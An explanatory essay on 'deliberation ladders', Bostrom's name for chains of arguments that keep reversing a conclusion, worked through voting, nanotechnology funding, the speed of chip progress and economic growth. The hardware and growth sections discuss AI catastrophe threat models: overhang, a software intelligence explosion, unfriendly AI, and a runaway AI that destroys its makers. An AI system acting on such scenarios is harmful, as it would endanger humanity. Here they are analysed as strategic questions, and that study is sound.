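# Deliberation ladders: when successive arguments keep reversing a conclusion, and whether the reversals end

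## What a deliberation ladder is

A deliberation ladder is a series of considerations about the same goal, called rungs, each strong enough to reverse the conclusion reached so far. For example, someone might decide that a project is worth pursuing, then meet an argument that it does harm, then another that it does good after all, and the reversals may continue. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in July 2014 in a talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good.

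In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) introduced the idea by reasoning in ten steps about whether to vote in a national election.

1. Voting helps to put the better candidate into office. Vote.
2. One vote almost never changes the result, and the time has better uses. Stay home.
3. A president's decisions affect millions of people, so even a chance of one in several million justifies the trip. Vote.
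4. If the election is lopsided, the vote is irrelevant. If it is close, about half the electorate is backing the worse candidate, so either the candidates are nearly equal or voters can barely tell them apart. Stay home.
5. This voter is a much better judge of candidates than most people. Vote.
6. Almost everyone thinks so, according to psychologists who study overconfidence, and they are wrong as often as right. Stay home.
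7. Anyone who has got through six steps of this must be unusually shrewd. Vote.
8. Anyone that shrewd has something more valuable to do with the hour. Stay home.
9. Friends will notice, and will think the abstention odd or disloyal. That costs influence the voter could have put to good use. Vote.
10. Standing by an unpopular conviction starts useful discussions, and the clever reasoning may even impress the friends. Stay home.

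The later steps got laughs, and Bostrom asked the audience not to get caught up in the details, but he meant the general point seriously. In the slides for his *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the eleventh step is blank. He told the audience that nothing suggested the ladder ended at the tenth step: "it's just that we ran out of steam at this point". He then asked how much reason anyone has for the conclusion they happen to hold when they stop.

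Bostrom defined a deliberation ladder as a series of crucial considerations about the same high-level subgoal that point in opposing directions. A crucial consideration, an earlier concept of his, is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort. The EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* traces the concept to an article he published in 2007. Bostrom compared it to a hiker's discovery that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The hiker's earlier small corrections to the route and calculations of how much water to carry are now worthless, because the needle bears no relation to north. For someone with a fixed standard of value, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration more narrowly, as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

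### Expected value and sign

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Its sign is positive if the action is expected to do more good than harm, and negative if it is expected to do more harm. Bostrom describes the sign of a thing as whether we want more or less of it. A sign flip is a change in the best estimate from positive to negative, or back.

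Voting makes a convenient example because philosophers and economists have written the sum down. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016), the expected value of a vote for candidate D over candidate R is

p × [V(D) − V(R)] − C

where p is the probability that the vote decides the election, V(D) − V(R) is how much better D would be, and C is the cost of voting, including whatever else the voter could have done with the time. The second rung of Bostrom's ladder is a claim about p, and the third is a claim about V(D) − V(R).

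Estimates of p vary enormously. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) recounts that one theoretical model has yielded both 1 in √n, where n is the number of voters, and 1 in 10^2,659 for a US presidential election. The model treats voters as identical weighted coins, and the answer depends on whether the modeller sets the weight at exactly 50% or slightly to one side. Ord derives a lower bound that needs much weaker assumptions. Before an election, a sensible forecast of the vote share normally has a single peak, so on at least one side of the 50% mark the curve can only rise or stay level towards the middle. The middle result is therefore at least as likely as the average result on that side. That side holds at least the underdog's chance of winning, spread over about n/2 possible results, so the chance of a decisive vote is at least 2 × (the underdog's chance) ÷ n. This is 1 in n in an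 even race, and 1 in 5n if the underdog has a 10% chance.

The floor applies to simple majority elections. For the American system, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state forecasts from the week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would be decisive. The average was 1 in 60 million, rising to about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most. Suppose the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in all. At 1 in 60 million, a vote for that candidate has an expected value of $500, against perhaps $15 worth of the voter's time, so the third rung easily outweighs the second. Ord gives the general reason in a note that Gelman published in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). The benefit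 grows in proportion to n while the chance shrinks roughly as 1/n, so their product stays roughly constant. Whether voting is worthwhile then depends on how the better candidate's value to an average citizen compares with the cost of voting.

Rungs four to six are harder to settle because they concern the voter's own judgment. If the voter picks the better candidate with probability q, the $500 becomes $500 × (2q − 1), since a mistaken vote does as much harm as a correct one does good. At q = 0.5 the vote is worth nothing, and once q passes 0.515 it covers its $15 cost. The fifth rung's claim is therefore far stronger than necessary, since being slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough. Below 0.5 the vote does harm, and it does more harm the more likely it is to be decisive, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher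 Freiman. The eighth rung raises C. Rungs nine and ten add the effect on other people of seeing someone vote or abstain, which the formula leaves out.

### Funding nanotechnology

Bostrom's second ladder was about public funding for nanotechnology, here meaning the ability to build things atom by atom. Parts of the ladder come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, and Bostrom said the same template would fit other technologies with large benefits and large dangers.

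The first rung is the technology's benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy, which favour funding it. The second is a reason against funding: the technology could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, and so create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The third is that if the technology is possible, someone will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first, which is a reason to fund it. The fourth is that, even if all this is true, the responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare. Funding should therefore not grow.

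The fifth and least obvious rung starts from the lack of preparation for the dangers. Hardly anyone is preparing now, and Drexler thinks hardly anyone will until a massive development project is under way. A project that starts earlier takes longer to finish because it begins with less advanced technology. If preparation begins with the project, starting early gives people more years to prepare, so the argument about time now favours pushing ahead at once.

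On the sixth rung, Bostrom argued that superintelligent machines or ubiquitous surveillance could remove much of the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of either. Humanity will have to face those dangers in any case, so it is better to face them before nanotechnology's, and funding for nanotechnology should wait. The seventh rung gives a tactical reason for a small group not to oppose the funding. Scientists would resent the campaign, and the group would lose the goodwill it needs for narrower safety work, where it has a better chance of achieving something.

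The first six rungs are about whether more funding would be good, but the seventh is about whether a particular group should campaign against it. The answer to that can be no even if the funding does harm, so the seventh rung reverses what the group should do without changing the sixth rung's conclusion about the funding itself. Under a strict reading of "the same subgoal", this ladder would end at the sixth rung.

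### Credence and updating

These verdicts are rarely certain, so it helps to put a number on our confidence in them. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rule for changing credences when evidence arrives. Credences in the possibilities that the evidence rules out fall to 0, and the rest rise in proportion until they sum to 1.

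Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that funding nanotechnology does more good than harm. They think the first big laboratory has a 50% chance of publishing a safety plan before it begins work if the funding does good, and a 25% chance if it does harm. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the funding does good in 60, and the laboratory publishes a plan in 30 of those. The funding does harm in the other 40, and the laboratory publishes a plan in 10 of those. If the laboratory then publishes a plan, only the 40 cases with a plan remain. The funding does good in 30 of them, so the new credence is 30/40, or 0.75.

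Suppose also that the good outcome is worth 10 units and the bad one −20. Before the news, the expected value of funding was 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Afterwards it is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = +2.5. The sign flipped even though the credence that funding does good was above one half the whole time. A credence above one half does not guarantee a positive expected value, because the bad outcome may be larger than the good one.

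### Evidence, arguments and guesses about other people

The safety plan is new information, but few of the seventeen rungs in Bostrom's two ladders add any. Those that do include the psychologists' findings about overconfidence and the observation that hardly anyone is preparing for nanotechnology. In most of the others, the reasoner draws a further conclusion from things they already knew.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain why the difference matters. You may know a computer's program but be unsure of its output, either because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see or because you have not worked out what the program does, such as calculate whether a remote digit of π is even or odd. Only observation helps with the coin, but thinking is enough to find the digit and ought to change your belief about it. Ordinary probability theory covers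 the coin but not the digit, since it requires at least as much confidence in whatever follows from a claim as in the claim itself. An ideal Bayesian already believes everything its beliefs imply, so no argument could be new to it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that assigns and revises probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, though they call it impractical. Ord's floor is an argument that should change beliefs through reasoning alone. It adds no election data, yet it should move anyone who took 1 in 10^2,659 seriously by thousands of orders of magnitude.

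Guesses about how other people will react are another kind of claim. Examples are that irresponsible developers will step in, that preparation will start only when a big project does, that scientists will resent critics, and that friends will think less of an abstainer. Rivals and colleagues, unlike a coin, respond to what one does and may try to predict it, so a conclusion about their behaviour can change that behaviour. Such guesses therefore call for game theory. A single rung may mix all these kinds of claim. The fifth rung on nanotechnology, for example, combines an observed lack of preparation, a guess about what would prompt people to prepare, and an inference about how long projects take. The parts still need separate analysis, because the rule for updating on evidence does not determine how far to move on hearing a clever argument, and neither kind of analysis predicts what a rival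 will do next.

### What the definition leaves out

Only considerations that reverse the verdict count as rungs, so a ladder leaves out those that confirm it or barely change it. For example, people who think about decisive votes nearly always ask whether a recount would make a single vote irrelevant, but recounts are not a rung because Ord reports that they leave the analysis essentially unchanged. Bostrom calls ideas that look important but don't yet overturn anything "crucial consideration components". These aren't rungs either until they combine with other ideas to reverse the verdict.

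A ladder therefore alternates by definition, because only considerations that reverse the verdict count as rungs. If someone weighs twenty considerations and fifteen leave the verdict unchanged, the retelling has five reversals in a row and omits the other fifteen. People also tend to pick stories that contain reversals. An altruist who went vegan and then met three more arguments for it would be a poor illustration of a ladder. The EA Forum entry instead describes one who goes vegan because of factory farming, then accepts that eating animal products causes more animals to exist, then decides that those animals' lives are bad enough to make this a reason for veganism after all.

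The number of reversals also depends on how finely someone divides the reasoning. The first three rungs of the voting example amount to multiplying a small chance by a large stake, and a voter who did that at the outset would have voted without changing their mind.

The reversals can still be real, and Bostrom thought thoroughgoing utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare over the whole future, were especially exposed to them. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results, but nobody has practice at improving the next billion years. The utilitarian goal is also hard to make precise, for instance if the universe might be infinite. Bostrom added that humanity may be near a turning point in its history, close enough to see some of what will matter but not what to do about it. He also noted that the concepts for thinking about this are recent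 and still leading to surprises.

He gave verdicts anyway, calling them very tentative. The talk included general advice on acting under such doubt and a list of things to want more or less of. In the list, he favored slower progress in nanotechnology and computer hardware and put a question mark beside economic growth.

Whether verdicts like these deserve any trust depends partly on whether the reversals end. A reader commenting on the forum transcript of *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* proposed watching the size of the corrections. If they shrink, there may be little left to discover, and if they stay large, there is probably much left. People have to act in the meantime, so they also need to know how much to trust the current verdict when the next argument might reverse it. Frequent reversals might mean that the subject is hard, or that the reasoner gives too much weight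 to the latest argument.

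## Should computing hardware progress be faster?

Most people regard cheaper and faster computer chips as a benefit. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom guessed that slower progress would be better because of the risks from advanced AI. He added that this argument was not conclusive, since humanity faces other existential risks too. The seven considerations on this question alternate less neatly than the steps in the voting example, because some support the previous one instead of reversing it, and one could support either answer.

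### How fast computing is growing

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold, during the surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia's chips.

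Those figures describe new chips. The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimates that in the latest year the stock grew 2.6-fold in raw computing power but 4.6-fold in its capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The two can differ because chips' performance at running AI can improve much more than their raw speed (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

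All these totals rise when companies buy more chips or when chips get better. Bostrom's question was about better chips. Slower progress in chip technology would slow the growth but not end it, because companies could keep buying more chips.

### Broad benefits

The first argument on the ladder favors faster progress because of what cheaper computing has already done. It made personal computers possible, and through them the internet. Sandberg, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), adds better chess programs, text processing and computer vision.

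Bostrom accepts these benefits but doubts that the most valuable ones still depend on better chips. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, he argues that hardware is already good enough for many tools that could help people communicate and deliberate. *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's 2015 reading group notes on part of that chapter, includes a reply from Kenzi Amodei that people could have made this judgment at almost any time and been wrong. Computing power probably seemed plentiful in the 1960s, and the progress that followed was hard to predict.

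Amodei's reply is a good reason to expect further benefits, but it does not show that they are large compared with the effects on AI. In the talk, Bostrom imagined an administrator in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. He said the main effect might be to speed up AI slightly, and that the administrator might well have made the world worse in expectation. Someone who thinks AI will be neither very dangerous nor very beneficial can stop at this first rung and favor faster chips. The later rungs all assume that hardware's effect on AI outweighs its other effects.

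### Less time to prepare

Bostrom's first reason for wanting slower hardware progress is that faster computers would probably bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. Slower progress adds less time the closer developers already are to the computing such AI needs. If they need K times as much as they have now, and computing grows g-fold each year, they will have enough in ln K ÷ ln g years. For K = 1,000, this takes 7.5 years at 2.5-fold growth and 10 years at twofold growth, a difference of almost two and a half years. For K = 10, the same slowdown adds only about ten months.

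The formula assumes that developers are waiting for computing. If they are waiting for an idea, slower chips may not delay AI at all.

The best reply to this rung is that extra years of preparation may add little safety if they come early. The nanotechnology ladder included Drexler's claim that serious preparation starts only once a big project is under way. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a similar assumption about AI. In his model, safety research makes moderate progress until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then becomes very productive for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Progress stays fast for about another year and then slows. If this is right, a year of delay before AGI adds less safety than a year of delay just after it. The pattern is plausible, but Bostrom assumes it without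 measuring it.

### Computing in place of understanding

Bostrom's second reason is that abundant computing might lower the skill needed to build AI. With enough of it, he said, you might succeed "without really knowing much about what you're doing", whereas with less, developers would have to understand more. Grace draws this trade-off as a curve on a graph of hardware against software. Every point on the curve gives the same performance, such as at Go, so a developer with more hardware can reach that performance with a worse algorithm.

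This rung depends on the assumptions that computing can largely replace insight and that people with more insight build safer systems. The fivefold yearly growth in the computing used for training supports the first, since developers would be unlikely to buy so much if it did little for performance. The second is doubtful. When chips are scarce, developers benefit from being able to get the same performance out of fewer of them. That skill makes AI cheaper, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone understand what goals a system has or how it will behave.

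A shortage might still help by keeping careless developers out. Chapter 14 includes the worry that plentiful hardware gives small projects a better chance, and that small projects are less likely to take safety seriously. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so small projects are not gaining ground in raw computing. However, it finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so small projects can soon afford what only the leaders could do before. Part of that fall comes from better software, which slower hardware progress would not prevent.

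### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that new AI software could use at once. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from the common forecast that machines would cheaply exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI would follow within about two decades after that. On this forecast, such AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the second step, because people can have good hardware without knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

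In his account of their talk, Sandberg reasons that if computing is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little left for further copies, and progress after that can be only about as fast as hardware growth. If software is the limit, chips will keep improving until someone finds the missing idea. People can then immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions, and those copies can work on improving AI. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

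He saw some evidence that software was limiting progress in machine intelligence. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. More researchers may not help much either. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten, because each experiment takes time and the next depends on its results.

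Most societies would be unprepared for an abrupt transition, which would also tempt developers to neglect safety to be first. Bostrom adds in chapter 14 that it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access. He sees one possible advantage, a better chance that the world ends up with a single decision-making power able to prevent conflict, but he thinks an overhang does more harm than good.

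If software is the limit, overhang is a reason for slower hardware progress. Suppose the missing idea is five years away regardless of hardware. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 98 times as plentiful by then, compared with 32 times if it doubles each year. The faster rate would allow about three times as many copies on the first day.

Part of Sandberg's contrast is out of date. He assumed that running the first human-level AI would take nearly all the computing its makers had. Modern systems need far more computing to train than to run, so a developer with just enough to train one can run a great many copies as soon as training ends. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. A large overhang is therefore possible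 even if a shortage of computing delayed human-level AI.

### Altman's case for earlier AI

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used overhang to argue for reaching AGI sooner, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow "takeoff", the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. An early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", and a slow takeoff would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe. Sandberg had considered the same remedy in 2010, removing the software limits while hardware was still scarce, but he presumed it would be very hard because otherwise somebody would have done it already.

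Even if an earlier AGI would mean a slower takeoff, it might not be safer. The years of preparation lost beforehand could matter more than the time gained during the takeoff.

Altman's premise also depends on what counts as an overhang, as commenters on the passage pointed out. He seems to have meant the gap between the computing that exists and the computing that AGI needs, which widens while chips improve and the software is missing. One commenter instead defined it as how much further developers could expand their use of computing. By that measure the overhang is largest early on, before anyone has spent as much as they could. An early AGI would then have plenty of room for a sudden expansion, so concern about an overhang becomes a reason against haste.

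Altman later set out to raise money to make AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) argues that this contradicts his reasoning, since more chips mean more overhang. Its author later commented that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

Altman could answer that chips don't pile up if developers put them to work as they arrive, because AI then improves in step with them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) offers some support, finding that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so few chips are likely to be idle. But owners can load new software onto chips already in use, and will if it is valuable enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing is outside the top laboratories, though OpenAI and Anthropic may absorb more of it within a few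 years. After a breakthrough, all of these chips could run the new software, and new factories would add to them.

### If computing is the bottleneck

Sandberg's two cases came up again in 2025 in a debate about AI systems that do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how such systems might set off very rapid progress by improving software alone, without waiting for new chips. The main objection is that AI research needs computing power for experiments, and even a million AI systems doing research would have to share the same machines.

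Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this objection with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

speed of software progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is computing and L is research labor, both measured relative to today, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. A negative ρ means that neither can do without the other. Forethought's example uses ρ = −0.2. If C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and the speed approaches (½)^−5, or 32 times today's, which matches the ceiling of about 30 that Forethought reports. A hundredfold increase in research labor gives only a sixfold speed-up. At ρ = −1 the ceiling would be just 2. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI makes the same point, that the length of a software-driven acceleration depends on how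 strongly the inputs complement each other.

A ceiling of 30 would still allow ten years of progress in four months, so a computing bottleneck does not guarantee a gentle transition. The ceiling also rises in proportion to C, which is another reason to favor slower hardware progress. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues that the growth assumptions in the case for explosive self-improvement lack support. If this is right, overhang matters much less, whichever input is scarce.

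A computing bottleneck can also create danger. If a government holds chips back, researchers can keep inventing algorithms that they can't run at full scale, then use them all at once when the restriction ends. Bostrom describes a related way that a pause on AI could backfire. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, its end could bring explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-year pause would end with about sixteen times as much of it. In an extreme case, he writes, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

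This argument is strong against a temporary ban but weak against slowing chip technology. A ban can end in a day, making chips already in warehouses available at once. If better chips were never designed, they would still have to be developed, and new factories take years to build. Chip export controls are like a ban in this respect, because a government can lift them quickly.

### Other existential risks

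Slower hardware leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that AI might have removed. Bostrom's example in the talk was someone who expects nanotechnology to cause extinction soon and so might want to "try the AI wildcard as soon as possible".

In a simple model of this argument, AI would cause a catastrophe with probability p if it arrived now, each year of preparation removes a fraction r of that risk, and other existential risks total h a year until AI arrives and ends them. Waiting another year is worthwhile if r × p exceeds h × (1 − p). If p is 10% and r is one tenth, a year's wait removes one percentage point of AI risk, so waiting is worthwhile unless the other risks exceed about 1.1% a year.

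Amodei, in *Superintelligence 27*, gives a reason to think that other risks are larger than they look. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of a civilization that has spread through space. Some step between a star and such a civilization, called the Great Filter, must therefore be extremely hard. A runaway AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilization that did. At least one approach to reasoning from our own existence implies that the hard step probably lies in our future. If so, the most likely danger is something other than AI, perhaps something nobody has thought of.

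Readers of the notes raised two objections. The first is that an AI might destroy its makers without leaving their planet, so it could be the filter after all. The second is that the known risks don't look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilization, which suggests that the filter is already behind us. The second objection is not decisive, since Amodei's worry is mainly about unknown risks. But it means that h depends on a guess about where the filter lies, and no record of past disasters can confirm it.

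### Computing for safety and defense

AI safety researchers also need computing power. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work has come from studying its most capable models. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that shared human goals could also help counter new bioweapons and prevent wars. Faster chips would bring both the safety work and these benefits sooner.

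Faster chips would also speed up the work that makes safety research necessary, so the argument holds only if extra computing helps safety and defense more than it adds to the danger. OpenAI wrote that safety progress needs to increase relative to progress in capabilities. Faster chips do not bring that about, because their owners can use them for either kind of work.

Safety researchers also need time with a capable model before a more powerful one replaces it, and faster hardware may shorten that time. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. He estimates that current leads are a few months. If cheap computing helps rivals catch up, that pause gets shorter. Safety researchers' need for computing is therefore a better argument for giving them a larger share of existing chips than for making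 chips improve faster.

### People alive now

Bostrom's 2014 slides quoted a blog commenter who saw no reason to care about the world after his own death: "I want it to go fast, damn it!" Bostrom's 2026 paper turns this attitude into a model that counts only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

The paper assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Waiting can be better still, because safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom writes the best waiting time as

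t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of a launch today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best course is to launch at once. When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting makes sense only if the risk today is above about 19%. At 20% the best wait is eight months, and at 50% it is a little over nine years.

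At a risk of 10%, someone who wants to minimize existential risk should wait unless other existential risks exceed 1.1% a year. Someone who wants to live as long as possible should launch at once, because an ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year outweighs the reduction in risk from waiting. They agree on every fact but disagree about whose lives count. If a ladder is a series of considerations about one fixed goal, changing the goal starts a different ladder.

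The result also depends on the state of medicine. *Superintelligence 27* warns that people who hold this view should become cautious as soon as they have a reasonable chance of a very long life by other means, because they would then have more to lose. Bostrom's 2026 paper likewise finds that effective anti-aging treatments would justify waiting longer.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In its preface, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyze which timing minimizes existential risk, but left this for future work that might never get done. So the paper does not retract his 2014 verdict, which rested on existential risk. He summarizes its advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then being ready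 to pause before using it fully. Faster chips would help with the first part, but would make the pause harder if they brought rivals closer to the leader or enlarged the overhang.

### Which rungs share an assumption

The arguments about preparation time, other existential risks and people alive now all depend on how much a year of delay reduces the risk from AI. If a year removes five percentage points, the value of preparation time easily outweighs the ordinary death rate, and almost certainly outweighs the other existential risks. If it removes a hundredth of a percentage point, the death rate outweighs preparation time, and quite possibly the other risks do too. Someone who revises this one estimate may change their answer on all three rungs, and should not count that as three separate discoveries. Safety research affects the same estimate, since computing affects how much researchers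 achieve in a year.

The arguments about understanding and overhang depend on a different quantity, how far computing can replace new ideas, and each is strongest under the opposite assumption. If computing replaces ideas easily, developers may build AI that they understand poorly, but they won't spend years waiting for a breakthrough while chips accumulate. If it replaces them badly, the wait may be long and the overhang large, but careless developers can't build powerful AI just by buying more chips. Both dangers can exist in a milder form, but they shouldn't both be counted at full strength, because that would require two incompatible forecasts.

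The remaining disputes are largely independent and concern the ordinary benefits of better chips, how a restriction on chips would end, and whether future people count morally. The 2026 growth figures strengthen the overhang argument, because a software breakthrough could now use an enormous stock of chips. They also weaken the fear that small projects will overtake large ones. The figures have no bearing on how much safer a year of delay would make AI, though more of the ladder's arguments depend on that than on anything else.

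| Rung | Favors | Key assumption | Can it be measured? | Shares a disputed quantity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad benefits | Faster | Valuable uses still depend on better chips | Partly, from past gains | None |
| 2. Less time to prepare | Slower | A year of delay makes AI much safer | The delay can be estimated, the safety gain cannot yet | 5, 6 and 7 |
| 3. Less understanding | Slower | Computing replaces insight, and insight makes AI safer | The first part yes, the second hardly | 4a |
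| 4a. Overhang, if software is the bottleneck | Slower | The key software arrives late, however many chips there are | Partly, by varying computing and labor in research | 3 and 4b |
| 4b. Sudden release, if computing is the bottleneck | Faster | A restriction would end abruptly, with chips ready to use | Chip stocks yes, future policy no | 4a |
| 5. Other existential risks | Faster | They outweigh the yearly fall in AI risk | No | 2 and 7 |
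| 6. Safety research and defense | Faster | Extra computing reduces danger more than it adds to it | Spending yes, its effect on risk no | 2 |
| 7. People alive now | Faster | Only existing people count, and AI would greatly extend their lives | Death rates yes, AI risk no, and the first part is a value judgment | 2 and 5 |

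## Does faster economic growth raise or lower existential risk?

Bostrom left open whether economic growth raises or lowers existential risk. Growth speeds up dangerous technologies, but it also speeds up the defenses against them and creates the wealth to pay for those defenses. The debate began largely in blog posts, where each argument seemed to overturn the last. Economists later put most of the same considerations into one model, and the disagreement shifted to how large each effect is.

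### Growth as a plain good

Clancy notes in *When Technology Goes Bad* that economists see better technology as the main source of the long rise in living standards, and judges that innovation has been good for humanity. Many people who question faster growth agree. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an altruist who cares only about the next few generations should probably make economic and technological progress their overwhelming concern.

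His doubt is about everyone after them. Progress has to slow down as it approaches physical limits, and people who live long after that will be about equally well off whether humanity reached the limits early or late. For someone who gives those people equal weight, the most important question is whether faster growth today changes the odds that humanity gets that far.

### Safety research that takes time

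In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that slower growth would be good news. He expected the long-run future to depend on a race between friendly AI, which reliably keeps humane goals, and unfriendly AI, which does not. He thought friendly AI would need a series of insights, each building on the one before. In his view, people could more easily assemble unfriendly AI from many separate pieces, and it would gain more from raw computing power. Growth pays for more researchers and computers, so he concluded that it would help unfriendly AI more.

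Suppose powerful AI takes 30,000 researcher-years of work that many groups can do in parallel, while making it safe takes 20 years of work that must be done in sequence. With 1,000 AI researchers, the AI arrives in 30 years, ten years after the safety work is finished. If growth doubles the number of researchers, the AI arrives in 15 years, five years before the safety work is finished. Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should take or avoid chances to help growth along, but he did not suggest sabotaging economies.

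Katja Grace replied that, even if everything else in the argument is right, growth should make research less parallel. Unless the population also grows, a richer economy means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher who spends less time in traffic can do work that would otherwise have taken two people, and can do it in sequence. This is convincing when growth means better tools and more free time, but much less so when growth draws new people and money into AI, as has happened since. The computing used for training has grown far faster than time savings could speed up a person's thinking.

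### The size of the effect, and war

Christiano replied mainly that any harm from faster growth would be very small. He broke Yudkowsky's argument into five claims, among them that AI's goals matter more than anything else for the future and that a 1% boost to the economy noticeably changes how much AI research happens in parallel. He gave each claim at most an even chance of being true, and put the chance that all five hold below 1%. He guessed that even if they all held, a year with 1% more output would make the future only about 0.002% worse. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss below about 0.00002%. He thought the benefit from a lower cumulative risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

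The point about war follows from a general argument. Growth mostly speeds up what people are trying to do. If it sped up everything equally, only the dates would change, but aging and natural disasters continue at the same rate, and wars and accidents speed up less than proportionally. Faster growth therefore lets humanity make the same progress with fewer wars.

Yudkowsky objected that almost anything, including things that have already happened, looks improbable once someone splits it into enough steps. He merged some of the claims and gave his own odds for the rest. Multiplying those odds gives the argument a chance of between about one half and two thirds of being right. He also doubted that moderately slower growth leads to world wars.

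Yudkowsky's odds are about whether the mechanism exists, not how strong it is. Putting a probability of two thirds into Christiano's calculation raises the expected loss to about 0.0013%. That is still much smaller than the benefit from less war if that benefit is 0.02%, a thousand times Christiano's original figure. For Yudkowsky to be right, the effect on AI research must be larger or the effect on war smaller, and neither he nor Christiano had measured these effects.

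### The same risks, sooner

Christiano also criticized optimists for inferring from past progress that more progress must be good for the distant future. If the world of 1900 had replaced the world of 1800, he wrote, the century would have been much more pleasant, but everything that followed would have happened 100 years earlier. Technology helps people solve problems, but it also brings the next problems forward at almost the same rate.

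Bostrom's urn metaphor illustrates the same idea. Each invention is a ball drawn from an urn, and a few of the balls would destroy civilization. Growth makes people draw faster but doesn't change what is in the urn. On this view, whether a catastrophe eventually happens depends on which technologies come first, not on how fast the economy grows.

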